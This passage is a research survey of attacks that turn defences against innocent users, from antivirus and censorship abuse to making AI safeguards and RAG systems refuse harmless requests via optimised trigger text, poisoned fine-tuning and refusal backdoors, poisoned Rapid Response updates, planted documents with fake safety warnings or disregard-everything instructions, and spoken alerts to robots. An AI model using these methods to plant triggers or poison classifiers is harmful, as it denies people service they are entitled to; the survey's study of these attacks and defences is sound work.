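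Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, investigated how easily someone could deliberately turn antivirus software against legitimate users. They first had to work out the malware signatures, which commercial vendors keep secret. Their method changes part of a malicious file and rescans it. If the scanner still raises an alarm, the method rules out that part. If the alarm stops, it divides the part into smaller pieces and repeats the test until it finds the bytes that the signature matches. The attacker needs only a copy of the antivirus program and some known malware.

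The researchers applied this to 9,969 malicious files and five scanners, including the open-source ClamAV. On average, 38% of the signatures were byte patterns. Most of the rest were fingerprints of large regions of a file, which are less useful for this attack. When the researchers inserted the byte patterns into harmless programs, 68% set off the scanner that used them. The rate was 95% for ClamAV and 23% for the commercial product that relied most on context.

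An attacker who could edit the victim's files directly would have little need for any of this. Wressnegger and colleagues therefore looked for files that store text from strangers, and demonstrated three attacks on them:

- Linux systems record failed logins, including the username that was tried. After guessing passwords, an attacker can enter a username that matches a signature, and ClamAV, if its owner has set it to delete or quarantine infected files, removes the log of the attack.
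- The email program Thunderbird stores many messages in one file. A single email with a suitable sequence can make the scanner quarantine or delete the whole inbox.
- The Chrome browser stored its cookies, which keep users logged in to websites, in one database with their names unencrypted. A malicious website can set a cookie whose name matches a signature, so that the scanner blocks the database and the user has to log in again.

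A scanner on the mail server might catch the planted text first, but probably only if both scanners come from the same vendor. Only 5.2% of the signatures fully overlapped with another vendor's, so text that one product lets through can trigger another. The paper suggests storing each sender's content in a separate file, as Apple Mail does with emails, or encrypting it. Vendors could also exempt certain files from quarantine or tie signatures to particular file types. In the long run, the researchers wanted scanners to check whether a suspicious sequence is part of working malicious code.

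### Censorship equipment

Some governments use equipment that inspects traffic crossing the country's borders and cuts connections that carry forbidden content. The equipment may keep blocking traffic between the same two computers for another minute or more, even if that traffic is harmless. *Your Censor is My Censor* (Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) showed that an outsider can use this "residual censorship" to block a victim's traffic by sending a forbidden request that appears to come from the victim.

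TCP's opening exchange should prevent this, because the forger can't complete it. But the equipment tested in China, Iran and Kazakhstan didn't require a complete exchange. One opening packet and one packet with the forbidden request were enough to trigger blocking. Checking that the exchange is complete is hard for a national censor, because traffic in each direction can take a different route and a single device might handle only one side of it.

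Bock and colleagues attacked only computers they controlled, sending the forged packets from Seattle and repeating each attack 20 times. Every attack in Iran worked, as did every attack in Kazakhstan that used HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol. Attacks in Kazakhstan that used unencrypted HTTP worked only against victims in some locations. Success rates in China ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the location and protocol, perhaps because the attacker's packets and the victim's often passed through different devices.

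These success rates come with an important condition. In Iran and Kazakhstan, each block applies only to connections from a particular port, a number that the victim's computer picks for each connection, and the researchers told their attacker which port to use. A real attacker would have to cover all 65,535 possible ports with two packets each, and repeat this before the block expires. In Kazakhstan, where a block lasts 120 seconds, that comes to

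2 × 65,535 / 120 ≈ 1,092 packets per second,

or about 634 kilobits per second. Iran's blocks last 180 seconds, so about 728 packets per second would do. The victim can also prolong the attack by accident. In both countries, any matching packet restarts the timer, so trying to reconnect extends the block. Victims do better to wait a few minutes or to connect through another address. The paper recommends that censors check a packet's sequence numbers before dropping it, and that they give up blocking later harmless traffic or at least tell users why it is blocked.

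The paper also recounts a 2014 incident involving VPN Gate, a volunteer service that helps people get around censorship. Its developers found that China's censorship system was copying their public server list and automatically blocking every address on it. They added some innocent addresses to the list, and the system blocked those as well. This let the developers control part of China's blocking for two days, until the censors began verifying the addresses. Bock, Alaraj and colleagues found that attackers can also misuse ordinary firewalls and intrusion-prevention systems, though in that case to amplify floods of traffic.

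### Three common conditions

These attacks work only when the defence acts on an automatic verdict, the attacker can forge the evidence for that verdict, and the penalty falls on someone else. Removing any one of these conditions can stop an attack. China's censors made the evidence harder to forge when they began verifying VPN Gate's addresses, and an intrusion-prevention system that drops only the hostile packet does not penalise the impersonated user. The automatic verdict is harder to remove. Chung and Mok expected administrators to turn off a signature generator if they had to approve every signature by hand, and a person would often be too slow to stop a worm.

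AI safeguards meet the condition that verdicts be automatic. Users expect an answer within seconds, so there is no time for a person to review each block before it takes effect.

An attacker can forge the evidence if the AI system reads web pages, shared files or incoming email. Such text is harder to authenticate than a network address. A server can test an address by sending a reply to it, but an AI system has no similar way to check whether an alarming paragraph on a web page is related to what the user wants.

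The attacker also has to know what triggers the safeguard. The antivirus experiments suggest that keeping the rules secret is weak protection when attackers can test a product as often as they like on their own computers. The operator of a hosted AI service has an advantage because it can see repeated probing and close the account responsible, but it loses that advantage if the safeguard is a model that anyone can download, such as Llama Guard.

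To block someone else, attackers must get text that triggers the filter into that person's request, because text in their own requests blocks only those requests.

All three conditions therefore hold for AI systems that read material from strangers, but usually not for a chat in which the user writes everything. The attacks on Autograph and SpamBayes work by changing the filter's rules, so using them against an AI safeguard would also require the developer to update it with poorly screened material that outsiders can supply, such as flagged requests or user reports.

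### Are these closer ancestors than flooding?

The antivirus attacks are a closer precedent for planted text than flooding is. In both, an attacker puts a short piece of text into something that belongs to the victim, and the defence blocks the whole thing. The comparison is imperfect because an antivirus signature is a fixed sequence of bytes, while a safeguard classifier may judge the same words differently when the surrounding text changes. Flooding is the better comparison for attacks that stall the classifier by overloading it.

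## How reliably can a safeguard model be made to block harmless requests?

Because a safeguard classifier processes trigger text together with the rest of the request, text that blocks one question may fail to block the next. Zhang and colleagues, in a study first posted in 2024, measured how well a single text works across many requests. The share of requests blocked ranged from nearly all on Llama Guard 3, which anyone can download, to fewer than one in six on GPT-4o, which OpenAI runs on its own servers.

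### Four kinds of attacker

The study considers four threat models, which differ in what the attacker can see and change:

- In white-box prompt injection, the attacker can add text to the user's template and has the safeguard's parameters.
- In black-box prompt injection, the attacker can add text to the template but can only send the model requests and read its replies.
- In poisoned fine-tuning, the attacker can't touch the template but supplies some of the examples that train the model.
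- In poisoned fine-tuning with a backdoor, the attacker does both. The training examples teach the model to refuse when a particular text is present, and the attacker then puts that text in the template.

All four fit the formal goal given earlier, except that the second verdict comes from f′, the safeguard after any tampering:

f(u + t) = 0 and f′(u + t′) = 1.

Prompt injection leaves the model alone, so f′ = f. Plain poisoned fine-tuning leaves the template alone, so t′ = t.

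### Searching for trigger text

For prompt injection, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a text a with the lowest possible loss, which is a weighted sum of three parts:

L(a) = E(a) + w₁ · length(a)² + w₂ · S(a).

E is low when the safeguard is likely to give the target response, such as "unsafe", to harmless requests that contain the text a. The second part of the loss penalises long texts, and S measures how close a is in meaning to the openly harmful request the search started from. A black-box attacker can't calculate the probabilities behind E, so they use the share of test requests blocked instead. The program makes small changes to the text, discards versions that block too few requests, and continues from the version with the lowest loss.

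Even without the search, an openly harmful request pasted into a template would make the safeguard block almost everything, arguably correctly, but anyone who opened the template would see the problem. The search makes the text easier to hide by making it shorter and harder to understand while it still triggers the safeguard. Against Llama Guard 3, a standard search method from jailbreak research produced texts averaging 179 characters, and the modified search cut the average to 40.

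Several of the examples printed in the paper contain words for weapons or violent crimes in the middle of nonsense, so a careful reader would probably find them odd, even though the paper calls its texts seemingly innocuous.

### How often the text worked

The harmless requests were general questions, programming tasks, mathematics problems, logic puzzles and reading-comprehension exercises. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack 20 times and averaged the results. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each model blocked when the attack had to work on all the tasks and could use any characters.

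| Model | Attacker's access | Text at the end | Text at the start | Text at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | White-box | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | White-box | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna | White-box | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
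| GPT-4o | Black-box | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

When the search was limited to English words without special characters, the texts it found averaged 30 characters and made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of requests. Also banning a list of toxic words lengthened the texts to an average of 49 characters but did not make them less effective. On the first Llama Guard, however, the same ban reduced the success rate from 93.1% to 81.3%.

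Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to attack, especially when the adversarial text wasn't at the end of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers paid little attention to induced false positives, but didn't investigate the cause.

Position matters because an attacker's access determines how much they can control it. An attacker who edits a template can put the text at the end every time, but one who plants text in a document usually can't control what comes before and after it. The random column is therefore the better guide to attacks through documents.

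Attacks also worked better on short requests, which accounts for much of the difference in success between tasks. The general questions were mostly under 300 characters, while logic and programming tasks often had more than 1,000. Presumably a few alarming words have less effect when there is more harmless text around them.

The black-box search replaced words with others from a fixed list, which Zhang and colleagues built from words that had come up often in the white-box searches. An attacker without white-box results to draw on might do worse than 85.1% on Llama Guard 3.

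An attacker who can't download a safeguard model can also optimise a text on one they can download, then use it on the target. Texts optimised on Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8% of requests, Vicuna 54.8% and the first Llama Guard 27.8%, but GPT-4o only 0.7%. These results support keeping a safeguard's parameters private, provided it isn't closely related to a public model.

### What the attacker needs first

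All these rates assume the trigger text is already in the victim's request. To show how it might get there, Zhang and colleagues made a mathematics assistant with AnythingLLM, a program for building LLM applications, and protected it with Llama Guard 3. Users can edit AnythingLLM's prompt templates on a settings page or in local files. The public database of software flaws listed 46 flaws in the program, most involving improper access to files. When the template contained trigger text, almost every request failed.

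Someone who can write to a user's files could also just break the program. The paper argues that refusals are stealthier than a crash. That's plausible when the safeguard already refuses requests occasionally, but a user who is refused 97% of the time will also look for the cause. The paper advises users to inspect their setup by hand if many requests fail, and deleting the inserted text ends the attack. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may therefore prefer a text that blocks fewer requests.

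### Two defences that disabled the safeguard

Zhang and colleagues tested two defences that other researchers had designed against jailbreaks. Random perturbation changes the request at random, which is meant to disrupt any carefully chosen text. Resilient optimisation adds defensive text, found by a search, to counteract the attacker's text.

Both reduced the attack's success, but only to about 40% at best. They also made the safeguard much worse on ordinary traffic, where detection of harmful requests fell below 30% and the false-positive rate rose above 10%. At those rates, the safeguard on the imaginary service from earlier, with 10 million requests a day, would let through more than 7,000 of the 10,000 harmful requests and block about a million harmless ones. The operator would be better off ignoring the attack unless it affected a large share of users.

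These results cover only two defences, with settings that Zhang and colleagues chose, so they don't rule out better ones. Adding a detector for manipulated text wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a way to make such a detector raise an alarm while the classifier it protects still gives the right answer. If the system blocks everything the detector flags, an attacker can use the detector to cause false positives.

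### Alarming words on newer safeguards

Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o are now old models. Several newer studies test parts of the attack, but none repeats it on these models' successors.

Trigger text works partly because safeguards still react to individual words. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that terms such as "bomb" could set off safety filters in harmless historical or medical discussions, even though the filters were large models and not keyword lists.

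Suspicious words alone are a weak attack, though. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested safeguards on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing one to three words typical of prompt injection, which is text that tries to give an AI system unauthorised instructions. With three such words, Llama Guard 3 blocked 0.9% of the prompts, Llama Guard 4 blocked 2.7%, Qwen3Guard blocked 3.5%, and Granite blocked the most, at 10.6%. Nobody had optimised these words against the safeguards, and they relate to prompt injection rather than the crimes and weapons in the earlier attack. But Llama Guard 3's false-positive rate was under 1% here and over 97% under attack, so a low rate on a test like this is weak evidence of a low rate under attack.

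### Harmless pictures that set off the guard

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, attacked safeguards that judge an image and a text prompt together. Their attacker slightly alters an ordinary picture and posts it online. When someone else downloads the picture and uploads it to an AI service, perhaps to have it edited, the safeguard rejects the request. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer, which removes the main practical obstacle to the template attack.

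The attacker can't know what the victim will ask about the image. Against Llama Guard 3 Vision, an earlier method that tuned the image on a set of guessed prompts succeeded on 96.5% of those prompts but only 68.7% of realistic requests it hadn't seen. Shi and colleagues also pushed the safeguard's internal representation of the image towards those of many different unsafe images, and their version succeeded on 82.8% of the unseen requests. Across four safeguards and two sets of photographs, its success rate ranged from 75.6% to 85.9%.

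The attacker could also choose which category of violation the model assigned. In about 80% of cases, Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled the harmless pictures as violent crime or as sex-related crime, depending on which unsafe images the researchers had used. Such a label could do more damage than a plain refusal if the service keeps a record of violations.

Simple image processing, which many services apply anyway, offered only modest protection. Against a weaker version of the attack that succeeded 78.4% of the time, JPEG compression reduced the success rate to 71.2% and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%.

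The attack needs full access to the safeguard's parameters. Pictures made for one safeguard worked on the others at most 3.7% of the time, so these particular images would have posed little risk to a service with a private safeguard. The paper describes the changes as imperceptible, but its evidence is a computed similarity score and some side-by-side pictures, not a test with human viewers. In the stronger version of the attack, each colour value could change by up to 16 steps out of 255.

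### Does reasoning protect a model?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted their attacks because it reasons, and that nonsense text has less influence on a chain of reasoning. Their attacks had similarly low success rates on Google's Gemini. But the researchers didn't test this explanation, for example by attacking one model with its reasoning switched on and then off. GPT-4o is also an odd example of a model that reasons, since OpenAI didn't train it, as it did its later reasoning models, to work through problems at length before answering.

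Another possible explanation is that the researchers had to attack GPT-4o without access to its internals, using a word list drawn from searches on other models. Lack of access can't fully explain the result, because the black-box attack worked well on Llama Guard 3. The type of model may also matter, since Llama Guard's only job is to output "safe" or "unsafe", whereas a chat model can ignore some stray words and answer the question.

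Newer evidence on reasoning is mixed. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports the most favourable result. Its safeguard, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about "killing" a computer process. No attacker had tampered with those prompts.

*Reflect-Guard* (2026) found that training a safeguard to reflect on its verdicts reduced false negatives from 291 to 103 but increased false positives from 34 to 142. All the false positives were harmless prompts that looked like attacks, including a story set at a hacking competition. The safeguard made fewer mistakes overall, but someone trying to get harmless requests blocked would have had more false positives to exploit.

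The image attack by Shi and colleagues is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether reasoning protects a safeguard. One of the four safeguards they attacked, ShieldVLM, reasons about how the image and text relate before giving a verdict. At the stronger setting, the attack succeeded against ShieldVLM 75.6% and 77.2% of the time on the two sets of photographs, compared with 78.7% to 85.9% for the other three safeguards. The models differ in other ways too, so even this small advantage may have nothing to do with reasoning. Reasoning also creates a separate weakness. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that planted text can trap a safeguard in analysis that uses 13 to 63 times as many tokens.

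### Teaching a model to refuse

An attacker who can influence training can make a model refuse harmless requests without finding a strange text. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train models on 10 examples, each pairing a harmless request with a refusal. After this training, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 2.3%.

With a backdoor, the rates rose to 77.8% and 12.5%. The trigger text was an ordinary, polite instruction that would be easy to miss in a template. However, the backdoor attack used 20 examples instead of 10, so the trigger may not explain all of the increase. Fine-tuning a hosted model produces a separate copy, so the attack harms only the people who use that copy.

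The weak results on GPT-4o may also reflect how little data the attack used. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained smaller open models on 10,000 examples, of which up to 1,200 were refusals on a chosen subject, such as men, lawyers or the US Democratic Party. They paired the same requests about other groups with helpful answers, so the models would learn to refuse the subject rather than the type of question. Four older models then refused about 88% to 91% of requests on the chosen subjects and only about 2% on others. With 2% of the data poisoned, the refusal rate was still 68% on Llama 2 7B and about 72% on the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

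The damage from this targeted degradation can spread to products built on the model. In a medical chatbot with 1% of its training data poisoned, refusals aimed at one ethnic group opened a 23-point gap between groups in how often the chatbot answered. Developers often download adapters, small add-on files that customise a model, from public websites, so an attacker can reach them by publishing a poisoned adapter, without breaking into anything.

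Al Mamun and colleagues argue that refusal is easy to teach because a safety-trained model already refuses some requests. The attacker only has to extend refusal to a new subject, which requires smaller changes to the model's parameters than teaching a new behaviour. In their tests, the attack escaped several methods for detecting poisoned models. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also found that refusal backdoors were harder to suppress than other kinds, probably because they rely on the same internal mechanisms as legitimate refusals. Removing the backdoors therefore risks damaging legitimate refusals.

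A refusal backdoor can also pass from one model to another. Developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes students that learned a teacher's backdoor this way, answering normal prompts but refusing when the trigger text was present. Their refusals included claims not to understand the question or to lack the ability to answer it, as well as objections to the trigger text with made-up reasons why it was invalid. Counting only a standard refusal sentence would miss these responses.

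Further training sometimes prevents the attack from working. *Watch your steps* (2025) tested refusals designed to appear only after the victim fine-tunes the model. They appeared after fine-tuning on some datasets but not on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, probably because Alpaca teaches the model to answer.

### Poisoning a current safeguard through its updates

Some developers now update AI safeguards automatically, much as the worm-signature generators wrote new rules. In a method called Rapid Response, the developer collects a jailbreak that got past the classifier, has another model write variations on it, and retrains the classifier on them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) says that Anthropic uses this framework in some of its safeguards.

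Researchers showed that an attacker can poison a classifier's training data by submitting a working jailbreak that contains hidden instructions. The model that writes variations of the jailbreak follows those instructions and produces harmless prompts of the attacker's choice. The system labels these prompts unsafe, so the classifier learns to associate their shared features with harm. The attacker can't change the developer's harmless examples or any labels, and doesn't need access to a user's computer.

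The test used Llama Guard 4 and a training set of 6,000 examples, half of them harmless. Only 18 poisoned jailbreaks were enough to make up about 1% of it. The results depended on what the attacker targeted:

- When the target was a format, the classifier blocked every harmless multiple-choice question, or every one written in the data format JSON. For questions in plain text the rate was 90.5%. The attack worked almost as well on exam questions from a different source.
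- When the target was a subject, the rates were 98% for professional law, 96% for econometrics and 47% for high-school biology. Across five target subjects the average was 77.8%, compared with 4.7% for other subjects.
- When the target was a product name, the classifier blocked 95% to 98% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT, and no more than 19% of those that mentioned Claude.

Without poisoning, the false-positive rate was close to zero on every format. Blocking everyone's requests was harder. With 5% of the data poisoned, the classifier blocked 39% to 50% of general requests, up from between 0.8% and 3.2%. The paper's introduction gives up to 88% with 1% poisoned, which is hard to reconcile with these results. A narrow attack is therefore more effective and harder for the developer to notice.

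The attack became more precise when the poisoned prompts came from the same collection of chats as the developer's harmless examples. The training data then contained similar conversations under both labels, and the product name was the only reliable difference between them. With prompts from elsewhere, the block rate for requests mentioning Claude rose from 19% to 48%.

Two defences worked better against poisoned jailbreaks than the defences against trigger text did. A separate model that screened incoming jailbreaks caught about 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Replacing the model that writes the variations with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, cut false positives on professional law from 98% to 0%. However, Huang and colleagues used fixed, handwritten instructions, and they cite other studies in which attackers adapted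 to Meta SecAlign and got past it.

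## Can one planted text block chosen users of a shared service?

An attacker can make an AI system refuse questions on a chosen subject by planting a document in a source the system searches. The attacker needs no access to anyone's computer and no influence over training. Most of the research concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents the system fetches for it. In the most recent tests, one planted document per question blocked about two-thirds of the questions.

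### Getting retrieved, then getting refused

A RAG system uses an embedding model to turn every document in its collection into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with each question and picks the k documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, where k is often five. The language model then receives the question and those documents.

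A blocking document, which is one planted to make the system refuse harmless questions, therefore has to meet two conditions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, write them as

d ∈ R(q, K′; k) and G(q, D) ∈ Y.

Here q is the question, K′ is the collection after the attacker adds document d, and R gives the k documents retrieved. G is the model's response to the question and the retrieved documents D, and Y is the set of refusals. The share of questions blocked is the share for which the system retrieves d, multiplied by the share of those that the model refuses.

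The first condition is easy to meet if the attacker can guess the question. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) put the question at the start of the document, since no other text would resemble it more closely. The system retrieved these documents over 97% of the time for the intended question and never for the other test questions.

The attack affects only people who ask about the chosen subject. A restaurant owner might want to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, or someone with a criminal record might want to suppress questions about it. The attacker doesn't know who will ask and can't single out a named person, but people who share an illness, an employer or a landlord often ask similar questions.

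Everyone else gets normal answers. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million daily requests to the imaginary service from earlier are about one company, and an attacker blocks 76% of those 1,000. That adds 760 refusals to the 49,950 harmless requests the service already blocks each day, an increase of 1.5%. An operator watching the total would probably mistake the increase for ordinary variation.

Like the focused attacks on spam filters, this attack depends on predicting the victim's words. When Shafran and colleagues reworded the questions, the system still retrieved the document about 60% to 80% of the time in nearly every test, but it refused only 2% to 16% of the questions. The attack therefore blocks a particular question more than a whole subject. It suits systems with predictable questions, such as those that fill in standard questionnaires.

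### From gibberish to fake safety warnings

Shafran and colleagues called their attack jamming. Their program starts with the question followed by 50 exclamation marks, and replaces the marks one at a time with words or pieces of words. At each step it tries 32 random replacements, asks the system the question with each one, and keeps the version whose answer is closest in meaning to a chosen refusal. Against six open models, the attack blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions the system had previously answered.

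Not all of these were safety refusals. The program was designed to trigger one of three responses, citing missing information, harmful content or misinformation, and the researchers counted any failure to answer as a success. A response that cites missing information doesn't classify anything as harmful, so the attack is broader than induced false positives.

Jamming had several practical weaknesses. The attacker had to edit the document and query the target system thousands of times, and the result was gibberish. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text, averaged 291 for the planted documents and 16 for ordinary ones, so a simple filter could separate them. The texts also worked poorly on models they weren't made for, blocking at most 19% of questions on the other open models and at most 13% on eight larger or proprietary ones. (One of these, Gemini 1.5 Pro,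 refused some harmless questions without any attack. Its filter flagged a question about where *Sex and the City* takes place as sexually explicit.)

The paper also argues that safer models are easier to jam. Llama 2 7B was the most vulnerable model and scored best on one trustworthiness benchmark. But that comparison covered only three models, and rankings on other safety benchmarks mostly didn't match. A model quicker to refuse is plausibly easier to push into refusing, but this is weak evidence for it.

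*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, an attack that needs no trial and error. The attacker plants a document containing the target question, an instruction to disregard everything else, and an openly harmful request meant to make the model refuse. On GPT-4, MutedRAG blocked 79% of questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, and about 25% of questions from two other datasets. Malware can carry a similar request to provoke a refusal from an AI that inspects it.

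With access to the retriever's parameters, Suo and colleagues also grouped similar questions and tried to block each group with a single document. On Llama 2 7B, this blocked 34% of questions from MS-MARCO, a collection of Bing searches, compared with 58% when each question had its own document.

Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SafeRAG* why planted refusals often fail. Filters remove a passage that merely says the answer is unknown, because it doesn't help answer the question, and models tend to ignore it when other passages contain real evidence. They instead disguise the planted passage as a safety warning, which says the other retrieved passages are badly distorted and tells the model to refuse for that reason.

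A filter meant to keep only relevant passages did almost nothing to stop these warnings, but a tool that condensed the passages removed them. Some smaller models, especially Baichuan 13B, resisted the benchmark's attacks better than DeepSeek or the GPT models did, perhaps because stronger models are more sensitive to warnings. The test favoured the attacker, though, because the warning was one of only two passages the model received. The benchmark also had just 100 questions, all based on Chinese news.

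### Inventing a risk around the question

These attacks mostly rely on gibberish or on instructions hidden in the document, and developers increasingly train models to ignore instructions that don't come from the user. TabooRAG, an attack by Li and colleagues, uses neither and instead links the subject of the question to an invented danger, so that answering seems wrong. If the question asks who someone is, for example, the document could be a fake court record that puts the person's identity under a protective order. The other kinds of invented danger are physical harm and prejudice against a group.

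The attacker never queries the target system. Instead, a language model writes the document and tests it on a stand-in:

1. The attacking model writes some fake competing documents, about half of which contain an answer to the question.
2. It picks a type of risk and writes a blocking document in the style of an encyclopedia or legal text, starting with a paraphrase of the question.
3. A retriever checks that the blocking document ranks among the top three.
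4. A stand-in model tries to answer the question from all the documents, and a judge model decides whether it has refused.
5. If either check fails, the attacking model gets the result and tries again, up to 40 times in total.

Successful ideas go into a library for reuse on similar questions. Without this library, the share of questions blocked on GPT-5.2 fell from 76% to 46%.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on nine models with 200 questions from each of three datasets, planting one document per question. The third dataset, Natural Questions (NQ), consists of search questions with answers in Wikipedia. GPT-5.2 wrote the documents and DeepSeek-V3.2 served as the stand-in, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only target the attacker had practised on. The table gives the share of questions blocked, excluding those the model couldn't answer before the attack. The last two columns show the older attacks'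 results on NQ in the same study.

| Target model | TabooRAG, NQ | TabooRAG, MS-MARCO | TabooRAG, HotpotQA | Jamming, NQ | MutedRAG, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.6% | 53.0% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 74.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 69.6% | 50.3% | 62.4% | 49.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.8% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 21.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.1% | 46.0% | 64.5% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2% | 56.4% | 80.0% | 29.8% | 13.1% |
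| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.3% | 65.5% | 77.6% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2% | 65.0% | 86.3% | 29.7% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 59.6% | 61.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% | 21.5% | 5.6% |

MutedRAG blocked 74.8% of the NQ questions on Llama-3-8B but only 5.6% on GPT-5.2. It blocked only 8.7% on Ministral-3-8B, which is newer than Llama-3-8B but about the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the system still retrieved MutedRAG's document for 94% of the questions, but the model refused only about 6% of those. The system retrieved TabooRAG's document for 82% of the questions, and the model refused about 93% of those.

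GPT-5.2 classified 508 of the 600 questions as far from any risk, so the attack didn't work only on borderline requests. The study counted "I don't know" as a refusal because the system's prompt told models to say this when they couldn't find an answer. When the researchers removed that instruction, 206 of 212 such responses became explicit refusals, which suggests that few of them reflected a real lack of information.

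TabooRAG still blocked between 53% and 78% of the NQ questions when the researchers added every document known to contain the answer, so the planted document doesn't work by crowding out the right answer. PoisonedRAG, an older attack that plants five documents per question, dropped to 12% or less.

Prompt-Guard, a small Meta model that looks for prompt injection, screened new documents before the system stored them. With this filter in place, TabooRAG blocked 62.1% of questions on average across the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The best earlier attack in each combination averaged 37.1%. The paper's headline result is the relative gain of 67.3%, which is 25 percentage points.

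That comparison depends heavily on the filter, which screens for the kind of instructions that several of the rivals use and TabooRAG avoids. Without the filter, TabooRAG averaged 66.2%, compared with about 61% for the best rivals. The fake safety warning from *SafeRAG* did better than TabooRAG on HotpotQA for eight of the nine models, blocking up to 99% of questions. TabooRAG's main advantage is therefore that it's hard to filter out.

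Other defences had mixed results on GPT-5.2. Rewording the question before retrieval cut TabooRAG's success on MS-MARCO from 68.5% to 43.8% but hardly changed it on the other datasets. This attack therefore comes closer than jamming to blocking a subject. A fake-news detector reduced success on NQ from 76.3% to 53.7%. The researchers also had a second model check whether the retrieved documents justified each refusal, but this made almost no difference because the second model received the same planted document and usually rated the refusal as reasonable.

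### Do models refuse for the same reasons?

Li and colleagues attribute TabooRAG's success on unfamiliar models to "alignment homogeneity", by which they mean that safety-trained models treat similar things as risky and refuse in similar cases. If developers teach their models similar rules, an attacker can refine a text on one model and use it to block another. Using a different company's model would then offer little protection.

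The transfer results show that attackers can tune documents on one model and use them to block questions on another. The researchers produced NQ documents with each of the nine models as the stand-in and tested each set on all nine. The share of questions blocked on a model other than the stand-in ranged from 42% to 85%, compared with a maximum of 19% for jamming texts. Documents tuned on the small Llama-3-8B blocked 83% of questions on GPT-5.2. The results were similar when Qwen3-32B wrote the documents instead of GPT-5.2.

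The documents were still somewhat fitted to the model they were tuned on. Those tuned on GPT-5.2 blocked 91% of questions on GPT-5.2 but only 53% to 68% on the other eight models.

The researchers also tested whether the same documents tended to block many models. If C is the number of models that a document blocks, and pₘ is the share of documents that block model m, they calculated

Var(C) / Σ pₘ(1 − pₘ).

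This ratio would be about 1 if the models refused independently of one another. It was 3.2, so documents tended to block either many models or few. The average agreement between two models was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Models may refuse the same questions because they share refusal rules, or because some documents are more convincing than others or some questions have weaker evidence competing with the planted text. Either of the last two would produce this pattern even if the models' safety rules differed. The researchers checked whether particular words and phrases accounted for the pattern, and found that these predicted refusals no better than chance within a given model and dataset. But this check counted words, so it couldn't measure how believable a document such as a fake court order was.

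The mix of risk types that worked on MS-MARCO was also similar across models. That is more direct evidence of shared criteria, though the attacking model chose which type to try, so its own tendencies may explain part of the similarity. Comparing TabooRAG on models with and without safety training would be a stronger test, but the paper doesn't do this. The results establish that the attack transfers and are consistent with alignment homogeneity as the cause, but they don't show that it is the cause.

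### Answers with nothing in them

Counting refusals can miss some of the damage. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted documents that led models to give fluent answers with no useful content. For example, a question about where a song came from might get a long discussion of the song that ends with a claim that sources conflict. The attack, called DEJA, produced these empty answers more than 79% of the time and outright refusals less than 15% of the time.

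The researchers think refusals are conspicuous, whereas Shafran and colleagues call them stealthy because chatbots already refuse so often. Both can be right, since a single user may think nothing of a refusal, but an operator can count refusals by subject and notice a jump. An empty answer wouldn't show up in that count, and users would probably blame gaps in the document collection.

### Robots that stop at a spoken warning

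Planted text can also arrive as sound. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studied robots that turn speech into text and pass it to a language model that chooses the robot's next action. An attacker could hide a cheap speaker nearby and play a phrase of one to five words that sounds like a safety alert. An attacker using a speaker targets robots by location, whereas one who plants a document in a RAG system targets users by what they ask. An attacker who compromised a shared speech-to-text service could reach a whole fleet of robots.

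The researchers tested four models in a simulated household robot: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model received a picture of a room, a task, the conversation so far and a transcript of what the robot had heard, and could choose from 25 actions. Without protective instructions, the models stopped the robot in about 10% to 40% of trials with an injected phrase. In trials without one, they stopped it by mistake less than 0.5% of the time.

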